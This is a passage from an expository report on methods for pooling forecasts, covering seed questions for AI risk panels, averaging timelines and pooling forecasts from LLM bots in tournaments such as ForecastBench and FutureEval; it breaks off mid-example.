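For questions that resolve late or never, an organiser can also ask forecasters to predict one another's answers. In the surprisingly popular method, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in 2017, each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of the group will give each answer. The organiser then chooses the answer that is more common than the group predicted.

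A standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60% of people say yes, but on average they predict that 75% will. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people get it wrong, so they too predict many yes answers. The method correctly picks "no" because it gets 40% of the answers, more than the predicted 25%.

This method could work for AI questions on which a few people have inside knowledge, such as whether a company has already trained a model that passes some benchmark. It works badly when two camps disagree and each overestimates its own support. Say 60% of a panel put the risk of catastrophe above 1% and expect 80% of the panel to do so, while the other 40% put it lower and expect 40% of the panel to put it above 1%. The average prediction is 64%, but the actual share is 60%, so the method picks the minority's answer. Both camps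 overestimated their own size by 20 points, but the larger camp's error had more effect on the average.

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) use a related method to weight probability forecasts. It gives forecasters more weight the further their own forecast is from the average they expect from the others. Only people with private information should expect others to disagree with them. However, the formula also gives a high weight to a contrarian with no information.

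Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. If both groups are trying to find the truth and see the same evidence, a forecaster's best guess of the other group's median should be close to their own best estimate. The organiser can score a forecast about the year 2100 immediately and use the scores as weights.

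Reciprocal scoring stops rewarding honest forecasts when forecasters know that the other group disagrees with them. A concerned participant who believes the risk is 20%, but expects a group of sceptics to say 0.12%, gets the best score by entering 0.12%. The choice of reference group would then largely determine which forecasters get more weight. Reciprocal scoring also rewards people for sharing an error, such as the recent underestimates of AI progress.

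### What a fair seed question about AI would look like

Hemming and colleagues recommend seed questions that draw on the same knowledge as the main question, have the same format, and are neither easy to guess nor hopelessly difficult. They prefer questions about future events to questions about past ones, and advise having at least two people who know the field check each question.

For AI timelines, suitable questions might concern the length of software task that the best model can complete six months from now, the computing power used to train the next major model, or how many companies will use AI agents for some task by a given date. Questions about past progress are riskier because researchers may remember the answers, and an AI forecaster may have seen them in training. Unpublished results are a good substitute. Cooke and colleagues note that people looking for seed questions often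 find existing but unreleased measurements, and organisations that test AI models hold many of these.

Most such questions depend on how fast AI is progressing overall. An expert who was surprised by that pace will be wrong about several benchmarks at once, and the calibration score will count one mistake several times. Calleo estimates that in three real panels, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, 18 to 21 related seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with strongly related questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts failed a test that only 5% should fail. Calleo's formula implies that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, they can't carry more information than about 15 independent ones, however many there are. At 0.5, the limit is about seven. An organiser should therefore mix questions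 about capabilities with questions about adoption, regulation and accidents.

Weighting forecasters by past performance is harder still for AI risk, because the disputed forecasts are small probabilities. To check whether one person's 1% forecasts deserve more trust than another's 0.1% forecasts, the organiser needs some of the events to happen. If each event had a 1% chance, the organiser would need about 300 independent questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one happen. Cooke's scores also don't apply directly to yes/no questions, and Hemming and colleagues note that nobody has developed the Brier score into a formal weighting scheme.

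A seed question on risk is most useful when the camps answer it differently. Blake, the sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find dangerous capabilities by the end of 2030, and Yael, the concerned participant, gave 31.5%. If their weights started out equal and changed in proportion to the probability each gave to what happened, Yael's would rise to 68% if evaluators found such capabilities and fall to 45% if they didn't. The change is modest for two people whose forecasts of existential catastrophe differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Reweighting them this way also assumes that short-run accuracy is a guide to judgement about long-run risk, and evidence for that is lacking.

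*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against known outcomes a key unresolved challenge. It adds that ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasters, has not yet covered the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

It is unclear whether any structured elicitation of AI risk has yet weighted its experts by performance. Several recent elicitations use the IDEA protocol, in which experts make private estimates, discuss them and then revise them privately. The organisers usually weight the experts' estimates equally. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses this protocol to ask how access to an AI model would change a criminal group's chance of developing and deploying malware. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes the median of the first-round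 estimates to limit the effect of outliers.

Organisers may not use seed questions partly because of the extra work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single model of ransomware attacks required 50 best guesses from each expert, each with an uncertainty range and written reasons. Ten seed questions would add about a fifth to that workload. They would be too few to support precise weights, but they could reveal experts whose intervals almost always miss the true answer and let organisers check how well an equally weighted pool performs.

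## Pooling whole timelines instead of single probabilities

Whether AI will outperform people at every task by 2040 is a yes/no question, but a forecast of when it will do so requires a distribution over dates, or timeline. A timeline is easiest to picture as a rising curve that shows, for each date, the chance that the event has happened by then. The curve also gives percentiles. For example, the 50th percentile, or median, is the date when the curve reaches 50%. The slope of the curve is the density, which is highest at the dates the forecaster considers most likely.

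An organiser can therefore average the probabilities at each date, average the dates at each percentile, or take the geometric pool of the densities.

### One pair of forecasts, three answers

Suppose Forecaster 1's timeline is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 2031 with a standard deviation of 3 years. Forecaster 2's is centred on 2061 with a standard deviation of 12 years. The forecasters have equal weight, and the organiser wants the chance of arrival by 2040.

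1. **Averaging probabilities.** This is linear pooling. The year 2040 is 3 standard deviations after Forecaster 1's centre and 1.75 before Forecaster 2's, so they give arrival by then a 99.9% and a 4.0% chance. The average is 52%.
2. **Averaging dates.** The two medians average to 2046. One standard deviation later, the forecasters are at 2034 and 2073, which average to 2053.5. Doing this at every percentile produces another normal distribution, centred on 2046 with a standard deviation of 7.5 years. It gives a 21% chance by 2040.
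3. **Geometric pooling of densities.** The organiser multiplies the square roots of the two densities and rescales the result, which is again normal. Each centre counts in proportion to 1 divided by the forecaster's variance, here 1/9 and 1/144, or 16 to 1. The pooled centre is (16 × 2031 + 2061)/17 ≈ 2032.8, the variance is 2/(1/9 + 1/144) ≈ 16.9, and the standard deviation is 4.1 years. The chance by 2040 is 96%.

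| Method | Chance by 2040 | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 52% | 2028 | 2037 | 2071 |
| Averaging dates | 21% | 2036 | 2046 | 2056 |
| Geometric pool of densities | 96% | 2027 | 2033 | 2038 |

On a graph, the average of the probabilities has a tall, narrow hump around 2031 and a wide one around 2061 that is a quarter as high. The curve dips between them, near 2040. The average of the dates has one broad hump that peaks in 2046, although Forecaster 1 gives less than one chance in a million that AI will arrive later than that. The geometric pool has one narrow, early hump, close to Forecaster 1's own.

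The geometric result depends on each forecaster's confidence, whether or not it is justified. If Forecaster 1 kept the same centre but had a standard deviation of 12 years, the pooled chance by 2040 would fall from 96% to 31%. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues) lists tracking moving objects with several sensors among the uses of geometric pooling. Engineers can test a sensor's precision, but nobody has tested whether a forecaster's three-year margin on transformative AI is realistic.

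Geometric pooling also gives a different answer if the organiser asks only about 2040. The geometric mean of the two forecasters' odds on that question gives 85%, while pooling their whole timelines gives 96%. Eventwise independence fails here for the same reason as when organisers split an outcome into parts, because a density splits "by 2040" into many short periods on which the forecasters disagree.

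Averaging dates has a similar weakness, because the result depends on whether the organiser compares waiting times by difference or by ratio. Counting from 2026, the medians are 5 and 35 years away. Their arithmetic mean is 20 years, which gives a pooled median of 2046. Their geometric mean, which suits ratios, is about 13 years and gives 2039. The other two methods give the same result either way.

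### Which average has done better

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) compared the first two methods in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* A quantile is the value at a given percentile, so averaging dates is a case of quantile averaging. They proved that both averages have the same mean and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. When they tested both on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, the quantile average did better, both when the average of probabilities was too wide and when it was too narrow.

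The difference in variance comes from disagreement between the forecasters. The variance of a linear pool is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means. In the example, that is 76.5 + 225, which gives a standard deviation of 17.4 years. Averaging the dates leaves out the second part. If Forecaster 2's centre moved from 2061 to 2161, the two centres would be 130 years apart and the pooled date would move to 2096, but the standard deviation would still be 7.5 years, the same as if the centres matched.

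Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, tested quantile averaging on the 49 expert panels that he and his colleagues had used to test performance weights. The calibration score of the quantile average fell below 0.05 in 28 panels and below 0.001 in 15 of those. The equally weighted average of probabilities scored below 0.05 in only 2 panels. Only 140 of the 530 experts scored above 0.05. Most of the experts were overconfident, and averaging ranges that are too narrow gives another range that is too narrow.

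Tests in other fields have given mixed results. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) reports that studies of electricity prices favour different methods and that a study of wave heights found little difference. In the paper's own test, on forecasts of weekly Covid deaths in the United States, quantile averaging scored 5.5% better than averaging probabilities for the country as a whole, but between 2% and 9% worse for each of three groups of states. Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between the two methods, with the balance fitted to past results, which improved the overall score by less than 1% over averaging probabilities. *Forecast combinations* reports that a 2017 study by Busetti found that quantile averaging beat both linear and geometric pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases. With timelines, quantile averaging averages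 dates, so an early bias and a late one can cancel.

Transformative AI has never arrived before, so there is no past data on which to fit a compromise. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, faced the same problem with epidemic scenarios that may never occur. They advise choosing a method according to why the forecasts differ. Averaging probabilities keeps the disagreement, which makes sense if each forecast describes a possible future, whereas quantile averaging discards it as error, on the assumption that the forecasts are noisy estimates of a single distribution.

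By that standard, averaging probabilities suits most AI timelines better, because they tend to reflect different worldviews rather than noisy measurements of the same date. Covid forecasts suggest that the best pooling rule also depends on how far ahead the forecasts look. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* that plain linear pools tend to be too wide for short-term forecasts. For longer-term Covid predictions, where the individual models were more overconfident, a trimmed linear pool performed best.

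Averaging dates makes more sense for interpolation, as Cooke points out. Suppose a panel has forecast when AI will complete week-long tasks and when it will complete year-long ones, and the organiser wants a rough timeline for tasks of intermediate length. The two distributions describe different events, and the answer should lie between them.

### When some forecasters say "never"

A forecaster may think the event might never happen. The curve then levels off below 100%, and the higher percentiles are infinite. Suppose Forecaster 2 gives "never" a 40% chance and spreads the other 60% over dates as before. Forecaster 2's percentiles above the 60th are then infinite, and averaging them with any finite date also gives infinity. The averaged timeline therefore levels off at 60% too, giving "never" a 40% chance even though Forecaster 1 gives it none.

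In general, averaging dates gives "never" the highest probability that any panel member gives it. If one member in a hundred put it at 60%, the panel's median date would be infinite. In the example, the linear pool gives "never" a 20% chance, and its median moves later by only half a year.

Geometric pooling can make the probability of "never" too low or too high. If Forecaster 1 gives "never" no chance, the pooled probability is also zero. If Forecaster 1 gives it 1%, the pooled probability is 34%, although geometrically pooling only the yes/no question of whether AI will ever arrive would give 7.6%. The difference arises because the two timelines hardly overlap, so pooling shrinks the probability of almost every date relative to "never", to which both forecasters give some probability. Disagreement about when AI will arrive therefore lowers the pooled probability that it will arrive at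 all.

Organisers can avoid infinite dates by asking forecasters to assume that the event will happen this century, but the median is then conditional on that assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a conditional median of 2050 and an 80% chance that the assumption is true. A single person with those two answers would give arrival by 2050 a 40% chance (half of 80%), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. Someone who gives arrival this century only a 40% chance can still report a conditional median of 2050, but has no unconditional median before 2100.

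Conditional timelines also need different weights. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of arrival this century, with half of that by 2035, and another gives 30%, with practically none of it by 2035. Conditional on arrival this century, their chances of arrival by 2035 are 50% and 0%, which average to 25%. But averaging their full forecasts gives a 22.5% chance by 2035 and 60% this century, so the conditional chance should be 22.5/60 = 37.5%. To get this from the conditional timelines, the organiser has to weight them by each forecaster's chance of arrival, 90 to 30. A survey that publishes only an equally weighted pool of conditional dates gives too much influence to people who doubt that the event will happen.

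"Never" also differs from "not before my forecast ends". Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) had to distinguish the two in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, when they pooled two weather forecasts of the first hard freeze of the autumn in and around Norway. One forecast ran to the end of December, but the other stopped on 15 November, so a simulation from it with no freeze means only that the freeze comes later.

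Cunen and colleagues' method for such cases, hazard blending, pools the chance that the event happens in each period if it hasn't happened yet. Once a forecast ends, the method leaves it out of later periods. Suppose two models of AI progress have 100 simulated runs each, and the second model's runs end in 2035. AI arrives by 2035 in 60 of the first model's runs and 10 of the second's, so the pooled chance by then is 35%. If AI arrives by 2045 in half of the first model's 40 remaining runs, hazard blending applies that 50% chance to the remaining 65% and gives a pooled chance of 67.5% by 2045. This assumes that the second model would have given the same chance for the later years, which is doubtful when the two models' results differed so much for the earlier ones.

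A linear pool with fitted weights did best on bias-corrected frost forecasts, with an average error score of 0.0723. Hazard blending scored 0.0735, and the better of the two single forecasts scored 0.0748. Methods with three fitted numbers did worse than either single-weight method, probably because they were fitted on only 19 past years. The comparison didn't include averaging dates.

### How AI Impacts pooled its survey

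In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. The survey's forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how many choices go into a pooled timeline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

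Half of the respondents estimated the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Either way, each person supplied three points on a curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points. Gamma distributions are skewed curves with two adjustable numbers, and they suit waiting times because they give no probability to negative values. They then averaged everyone's curves at each date, with equal weight on the two versions of the question. AI Impacts researchers had already fitted gamma curves by least squares and averaged them for their 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

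The pooled curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060.

Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, and the researchers entered 100,000,000 years. This didn't distort the pooled forecast, because they averaged probabilities, and these respondents each contributed a probability of zero at every date of interest. If they had averaged dates, these answers would have dominated the result. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers to a related question, about when machines could take over every occupation. The median respondent expected a 50% chance in 70 years, but the mean answer was about 784,000 years, almost entirely because of the 100,000,000-year entries.

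The results depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The pooled 50% date was 34 years away among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, but only 17 years away among those who gave years for fixed probabilities. Grace and colleagues didn't know which version was more accurate, so they compromised by weighting the two equally, which gave a combined date of 2047, 24 years away.

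Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The pooled 50% date for automating all occupations was 2116, 69 years later than for all tasks, although an occupation is arguably just a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap. The occupation question came after others about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about those jobs may have made respondents more cautious. Only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

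Adamczewski reanalysed the data to see how much the processing mattered. A gamma curve can match two points exactly but usually not three, and some fits were poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Yet replacing the gamma curves with curves that passed through every point barely changed the pooled timeline, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

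Replacing the mean of the curves with their median mattered more. It made the pooled timeline narrower, with later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the mean curve for occupations passed 20% in 2051 but didn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents expected automation much later or never, which kept the mean low. Taking the median probability at each date gives the same curve as taking the median date at each percentile. Adamczewski chose the median for this reason but had very little confidence that it was an improvement. For 2080 and 2100, the probabilities for occupations formed one cluster near zero and another near one, so neither the mean nor the median described a typical respondent.

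He also tried taking the geometric mean of the odds at each date. This failed on the raw curves because so many of them were very close to 0 or 1. When he raised every probability below 10% to 10% and lowered every one above 90% to 90%, he got roughly the same timeline as with the arithmetic mean. But those bounds are hard to defend because the survey asked half its respondents for the dates by which they would assign probabilities of 10% and 90%.

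Adamczewski's preferred summary gives the task and occupation questions equal weight and takes the median curve, which reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. Much of the difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from including the occupation question, which many readers of the original survey never heard about. He found seven papers that cited either result, and six of them gave only the earlier date, for tasks.

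### Pooling quantitative models

Quantitative models of AI progress also produce timelines, and pooling these raises the question of how much the models have in common. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in significant part because the group now expects AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

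The same group built both models, so multiplying their densities as if they were separate sources would count the group's shared judgements twice. Averaging their probabilities is reasonable if the organiser thinks either view of the speed-up could be right. If the new model simply corrects a mistake in the old one, the old one should get no weight.

Shared inputs can make a set of models look far more informative than it is. Suppose several models use the same forecast of growth in computing power, and errors in that forecast shift all their dates by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 4 years. Each model also has independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 years. A single model's date then has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 years.

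| Number of models | Standard deviation if all errors were independent | Actual standard deviation of the average date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 2 | 3.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 | 1.6 years | 4.1 years |

Multiplying the densities of ten such models would give the standard deviation of 1.6 years in the middle column, less than half the true uncertainty. Adding more models can never bring the true uncertainty below 4 years, because they all share the same error about computing power. A better forecast of computing power would help more than another ten models. Equally weighted geometric pooling would keep the standard deviation at 5 years, slightly too wide but a much smaller mistake.

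If the organiser can run the models, a more exact solution is to draw one value for growth in computing power in each simulation and use it in every model, so that the shared input varies once instead of ten times. The organiser can then combine the models' separate parts within each simulation and average the results over all the draws.

A weighted average of probabilities is the right way to combine models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. Suppose Forecaster 1's timeline came from a model in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development, and Forecaster 2's from a model in which it doesn't. If exactly one of these assumptions holds and the first has a 25% chance of being true, the chance of arrival by 2040 is 0.25 × 99.9% + 0.75 × 4.0%, or 28%. Averaging the dates with the same weights would give a median in 2053 or 2054, which is earlier than the second model's median even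 though the first model gives almost no chance of arrival that late.

In 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters combined several versions of their own model in this way. They used three guides to estimate how much computing power and algorithmic progress it would take to fully automate coding: how much AI speeds up AI research, how much revenue AI earns, and how long a task it can complete. They then took a mixture of the resulting forecasts, with most of the weight on the guide based on AI research speedup.

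The three guides all estimate the same requirement, and all could be roughly right. If their errors were independent, combining them should give a narrower estimate than any one of them, which a mixture can't do. But the three versions of the model share everything else, including the trends in computing power and labour, so any narrowing should apply only to the estimate of the requirement. A mixture will probably be somewhat too wide, but for a model of something that has never happened, that is a safer error than the false precision of treating three versions of one model as independent.

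## Pooling forecasts made by AI models

AI systems became accurate enough to join a panel of skilled forecasters only in 2026. ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions whose answers aren't yet known, then scores the forecasts as the answers arrive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. But the institute last collected superforecasters' own forecasts in 2024, so it has to extrapolate their accuracy to newer questions.

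In FutureEval, a series of tournaments on Metaculus, bots compete against ten professional forecasters. A bot is an LLM plus the software that feeds it news and instructions. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −1.25 against the professionals in spring 2026, where 0 would be a tie. The bots had scored −20.03 a year earlier, and they improved again to −0.26 in summer 2026. The professionals still do better as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and Wilson counts four who did so in the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August.

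Unlike a human panellist, an AI model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers, so an organiser can pool repeated runs of one model as well as forecasts from different models. Pooling repeated runs cancels random noise, but cancelling the errors that a model makes every time requires pooling it with a different model.

### Repeated runs of one model

A bot's forecast can vary from run to run because LLMs choose their words partly at random and a web search may find different articles each time. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that deals with this variation by running ten agents on each question, each doing its own research and giving its own forecast.

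On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes nine tenths of the random variance. Noise therefore added about 0.0047 to the single run's score, and an unlimited number of runs would score about 0.1135. Most of the benefit comes from the first few runs. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from prediction markets, the score improved sharply between one run and five, but only slightly between five and fifteen.

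The system scored almost the same with the median (0.1138) as with a trimmed mean (0.1142), presumably because runs of one model seldom differ enough for the choice of average to matter. Other ways of combining the ten runs made more difference.

| How the system produces its forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| An LLM picks the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| An LLM reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
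| Mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| An LLM looks up the disputed facts, and changes the mean only if confident | 0.1125 |
| Mean of the ten, with its log odds multiplied by 1.73 | 0.1076 |

Alur and colleagues found that an LLM asked to weigh the ten forecasts gave too much attention to outliers. It did better when it researched disagreements further, for example by checking a base rate on which two agents differed.

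Extremizing helped most. Alur and colleagues found that LLMs hedge, for example by forecasting 60% when 85% would be right, and extremizing corrects for this. The usual justification, that extremizing combines separate evidence, barely applies to ten runs of one model, because they share nearly all their evidence. Alur and colleagues took the factor of 1.73 from Neyman and Roughgarden to avoid fitting it to the test questions. When they fitted a correction on a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, and the gain was a little over half as large as with 1.73.

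### Errors that models share

Adding a second model to a pool helps less if it makes errors on the same questions as the first. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions, and measured each model's error as its forecast minus the outcome. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

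Under Satopää and colleagues' formula for overlapping evidence, these three models, with a correlation of 0.77, are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1.3. Human forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 could be equivalent to up to five independent ones.

This comparison is a little unfair to the models. If one forecaster always says 40% and another always says 60%, their errors are perfectly correlated, because both errors change only with the outcome. Some of the 0.77 correlation therefore comes from the outcomes, which affect every forecaster's errors. The models were also old and answered from memory, without searching for news. Even so, averaging can't remove an error that all the models make, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

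If models made independent errors, an organiser could take the most accurate ones, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves for LLM ensembles in general. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be the better addition. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues tested this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) on 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, using GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller open model that they had trained on forecasting questions. They scored the linear pool for all 101 possible combinations of five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one model.

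The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from GPT-5, Gemini and Grok. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best team without GPT-5 or the best without Gemini scored less than 0.1 points lower, because each could replace the other.

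These differences are small and come from a small test. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they give no confidence intervals. They consider the order of the contributions more reliable than their sizes. The idea has still spread among bot makers. The best open-source entry in the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, which came eleventh, includes Grok because its forecasts correlate weakly with the other models'. It pools the forecasts by taking their median.

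### When more bots make the pool worse

FutureEval shows the effect of adding more forecasters to a team. Metaculus ranked the bots on questions that the professionals didn't answer, formed teams from the top-ranked bots, and scored each team against the professionals on 99 other questions.

| Bot team | Score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Spring 2026, best bot alone | −4.51 |
| Spring 2026, teams of 2 to 10 | about −2 |
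| Spring 2026, larger teams | falling until about 50 bots, then level |
| Summer 2026, top 10 | −0.26 |
| Summer 2026, all 274 bots | −12.08 |

On a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. A score of −4.5 therefore means the bot typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 4% smaller than the professionals did, and −12 means about 11% smaller.

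In its spring analysis, Metaculus used the median for yes/no questions and rescaled medians for multiple-choice ones. For numeric questions it averaged the whole distributions, which is linear pooling. The table therefore can't show whether geometric pooling would have done better.

The differences among the small teams could easily be noise. The 95% confidence interval for the spring top ten ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is wider than the gap between the best bot and the best small team. The four-bot team scored highest, but Metaculus doesn't claim that four bots are better than two or ten. It does consider the decline in the larger teams real. The decline recurred on a larger scale in the summer tournament, where every team of 30 or more did worse than the top ten.

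Including all the bots in the median makes it worse because the additional bots are less accurate and many of them are near copies. Metaculus ran more than a third of the 173 spring bots, using almost the same prompt for each, so over 60 of the forecasts in the median came from a single way of approaching questions.

### Learning weights for models

An organiser can fit weights for AI models far more easily than for people, because a model will answer thousands of questions. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. They sorted 70 LLM forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, so that the members of each group had all answered the same set of more than 1,000 questions. In each group they set aside the most accurate model and pooled the forecasts of pairs of the others, 1,121 pairs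 in all. They fitted the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the rest.

| Pooling rule | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the best model | Share of all pairs that did |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% |
| Log odds, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 8 of 16 | 6.2% |
| Geometric pool | 8 of 16 | 4.6% |

The last column is the better guide for an organiser, because the 11 successes come from choosing the best of about 70 pairs per group after seeing the test results, which an organiser can't do in advance. The best single model was also chosen using the test results, which makes it harder to beat. A typical pair with learned weights still did worse than the strongest model. But learning the weights clearly helped, since 96% of pairs with learned weights did at least as well as both of their members, compared with 66% of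 pairs combined by the plain mean. Adding a third model raised the number of successful groups from 11 to 12, but with four or five models it was 11 again.

Learned linear pooling had an advantage because its weights, unlike those in standard linear pooling, didn't have to add up to 1. With weights of 0.4 and 0.4, two forecasts of 50% become 40%, so the rule can correct models that predict "yes" too often, as Spiro's did. The log-odds rule could only push forecasts towards or away from 50%. This contrast may explain some of the difference between the first two rows. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating single models can't, in general, account for the gains from pairing them. However, their random split put related questions on both sides, such as two questions about the same pair of events, so the learned weights probably look somewhat better than they would on new events.

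Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, got a larger gain from learned weights, but under more unusual conditions. He asked 15 LLMs about 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold and told them to answer from memory. He fitted a logistic regression and a small neural network on 160 older questions, then tested them on 94 questions that resolved after every LLM's training data ended.

| Method, 94 newer questions | Brier score |
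|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the 15 forecasts | 0.241 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The ordinary pools did much worse than a forecaster who knows nothing, and the best learned rule did only slightly better than that forecaster. Douven attributes the gain to diversity, because the regression gave the largest weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors differed from the rest, rather than to the most accurate models. Diversity explains part of the gain, but the plain mean also didn't separate true statements from false ones at all, while both learned rules did to some extent.

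But much of the gain probably came from keeping forecasts near 50%. Douven also found a simple formula that scored 0.243. It subtracts Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's, treats the difference as log odds, and converts it into a probability. Since the difference lies between −1 and 1, the formula always returns between 27% and 73%. On questions where the models' forecasts are confident but inaccurate, any rule that stays near 50% will look good by comparison.

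Alur and colleagues found the opposite, that pushing forecasts away from 50% gave the largest improvement. The difference is probably due to access to news. On 64 live markets, their own system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. An organiser can't apply a correction from one AI forecaster to another that gets its information differently.

### Answers in the training data

An LLM's training data ends at a cutoff date. If a question resolved before then, the answer may be in that data, so the model's apparent forecasting skill may be partly recall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was on the right side of 50% for 70% of Douven's questions that resolved before its cutoff but only 44% of those that resolved later.

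Contamination of this kind can distort a comparison between groups of models. Douven pooled forecasts from ten large commercial models and five small ones that run on an ordinary computer. On his main set of 208 questions, the small models' mean forecast had a Brier score 35.8% higher (worse) than the large models'. On the 94 uncontaminated questions, the gap was 8.9%. It narrowed almost entirely because the large models' score worsened from 0.254 to 0.312.

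Douven concludes that much of the large models' advantage came from knowledge of outcomes rather than better reasoning. The evidence for the role of outcome knowledge is convincing, but the case against better reasoning is less so. On the uncontaminated questions, both groups had almost no relevant information and did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, so the small gap between them doesn't reveal much about how well either would reason if given the news.

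A pooling method that learns its weights from old questions will give too much weight to the model with the latest training cutoff. That model was trained on the most answers, an advantage that disappears on questions about the future. Douven's ranking of the models changed a lot when he removed the contaminated questions. Claude Opus fell from 2nd to 9th, and the much smaller LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from 14th to 6th.

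Search can also leak answers, for example when somebody has updated a web page but left the old date on it. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained leaked information. Removing every forecast that their detector flagged changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. It is safer to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench and FutureEval do, and to fit weights only on those questions.

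### Mixing human and AI forecasts

Humans and AI models may make different mistakes, which is the best reason to pool their forecasts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Abels and Lenaerts with groups of 2 to 16 members. Mixed groups did better than groups of only humans or only LLMs. The LLMs were more accurate individually, and the humans were more varied.

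Alur and colleagues combined their system's forecasts with market prices, which reflect the bets of many human traders. On the 1,610 market questions, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. A linear pool that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either. The margin is less certain than it would be with 1,610 independent questions, because these came from 322 markets, each sampled on five dates.

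On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, pooling the system's forecasts with the market price scored 0.079, worse than the system alone at 0.075 but better than the market at 0.097 (lower is better). The system already had the price in its prompt, and without it scored 0.085. The price therefore improved the system's forecasts before any pooling, although Alur and colleagues take the result to mean that it added nothing to them.

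A model that has the human forecast in its input is therefore not a separate source. Suppose a market puts the chance of an event at 30%, and a model finds independent evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't.

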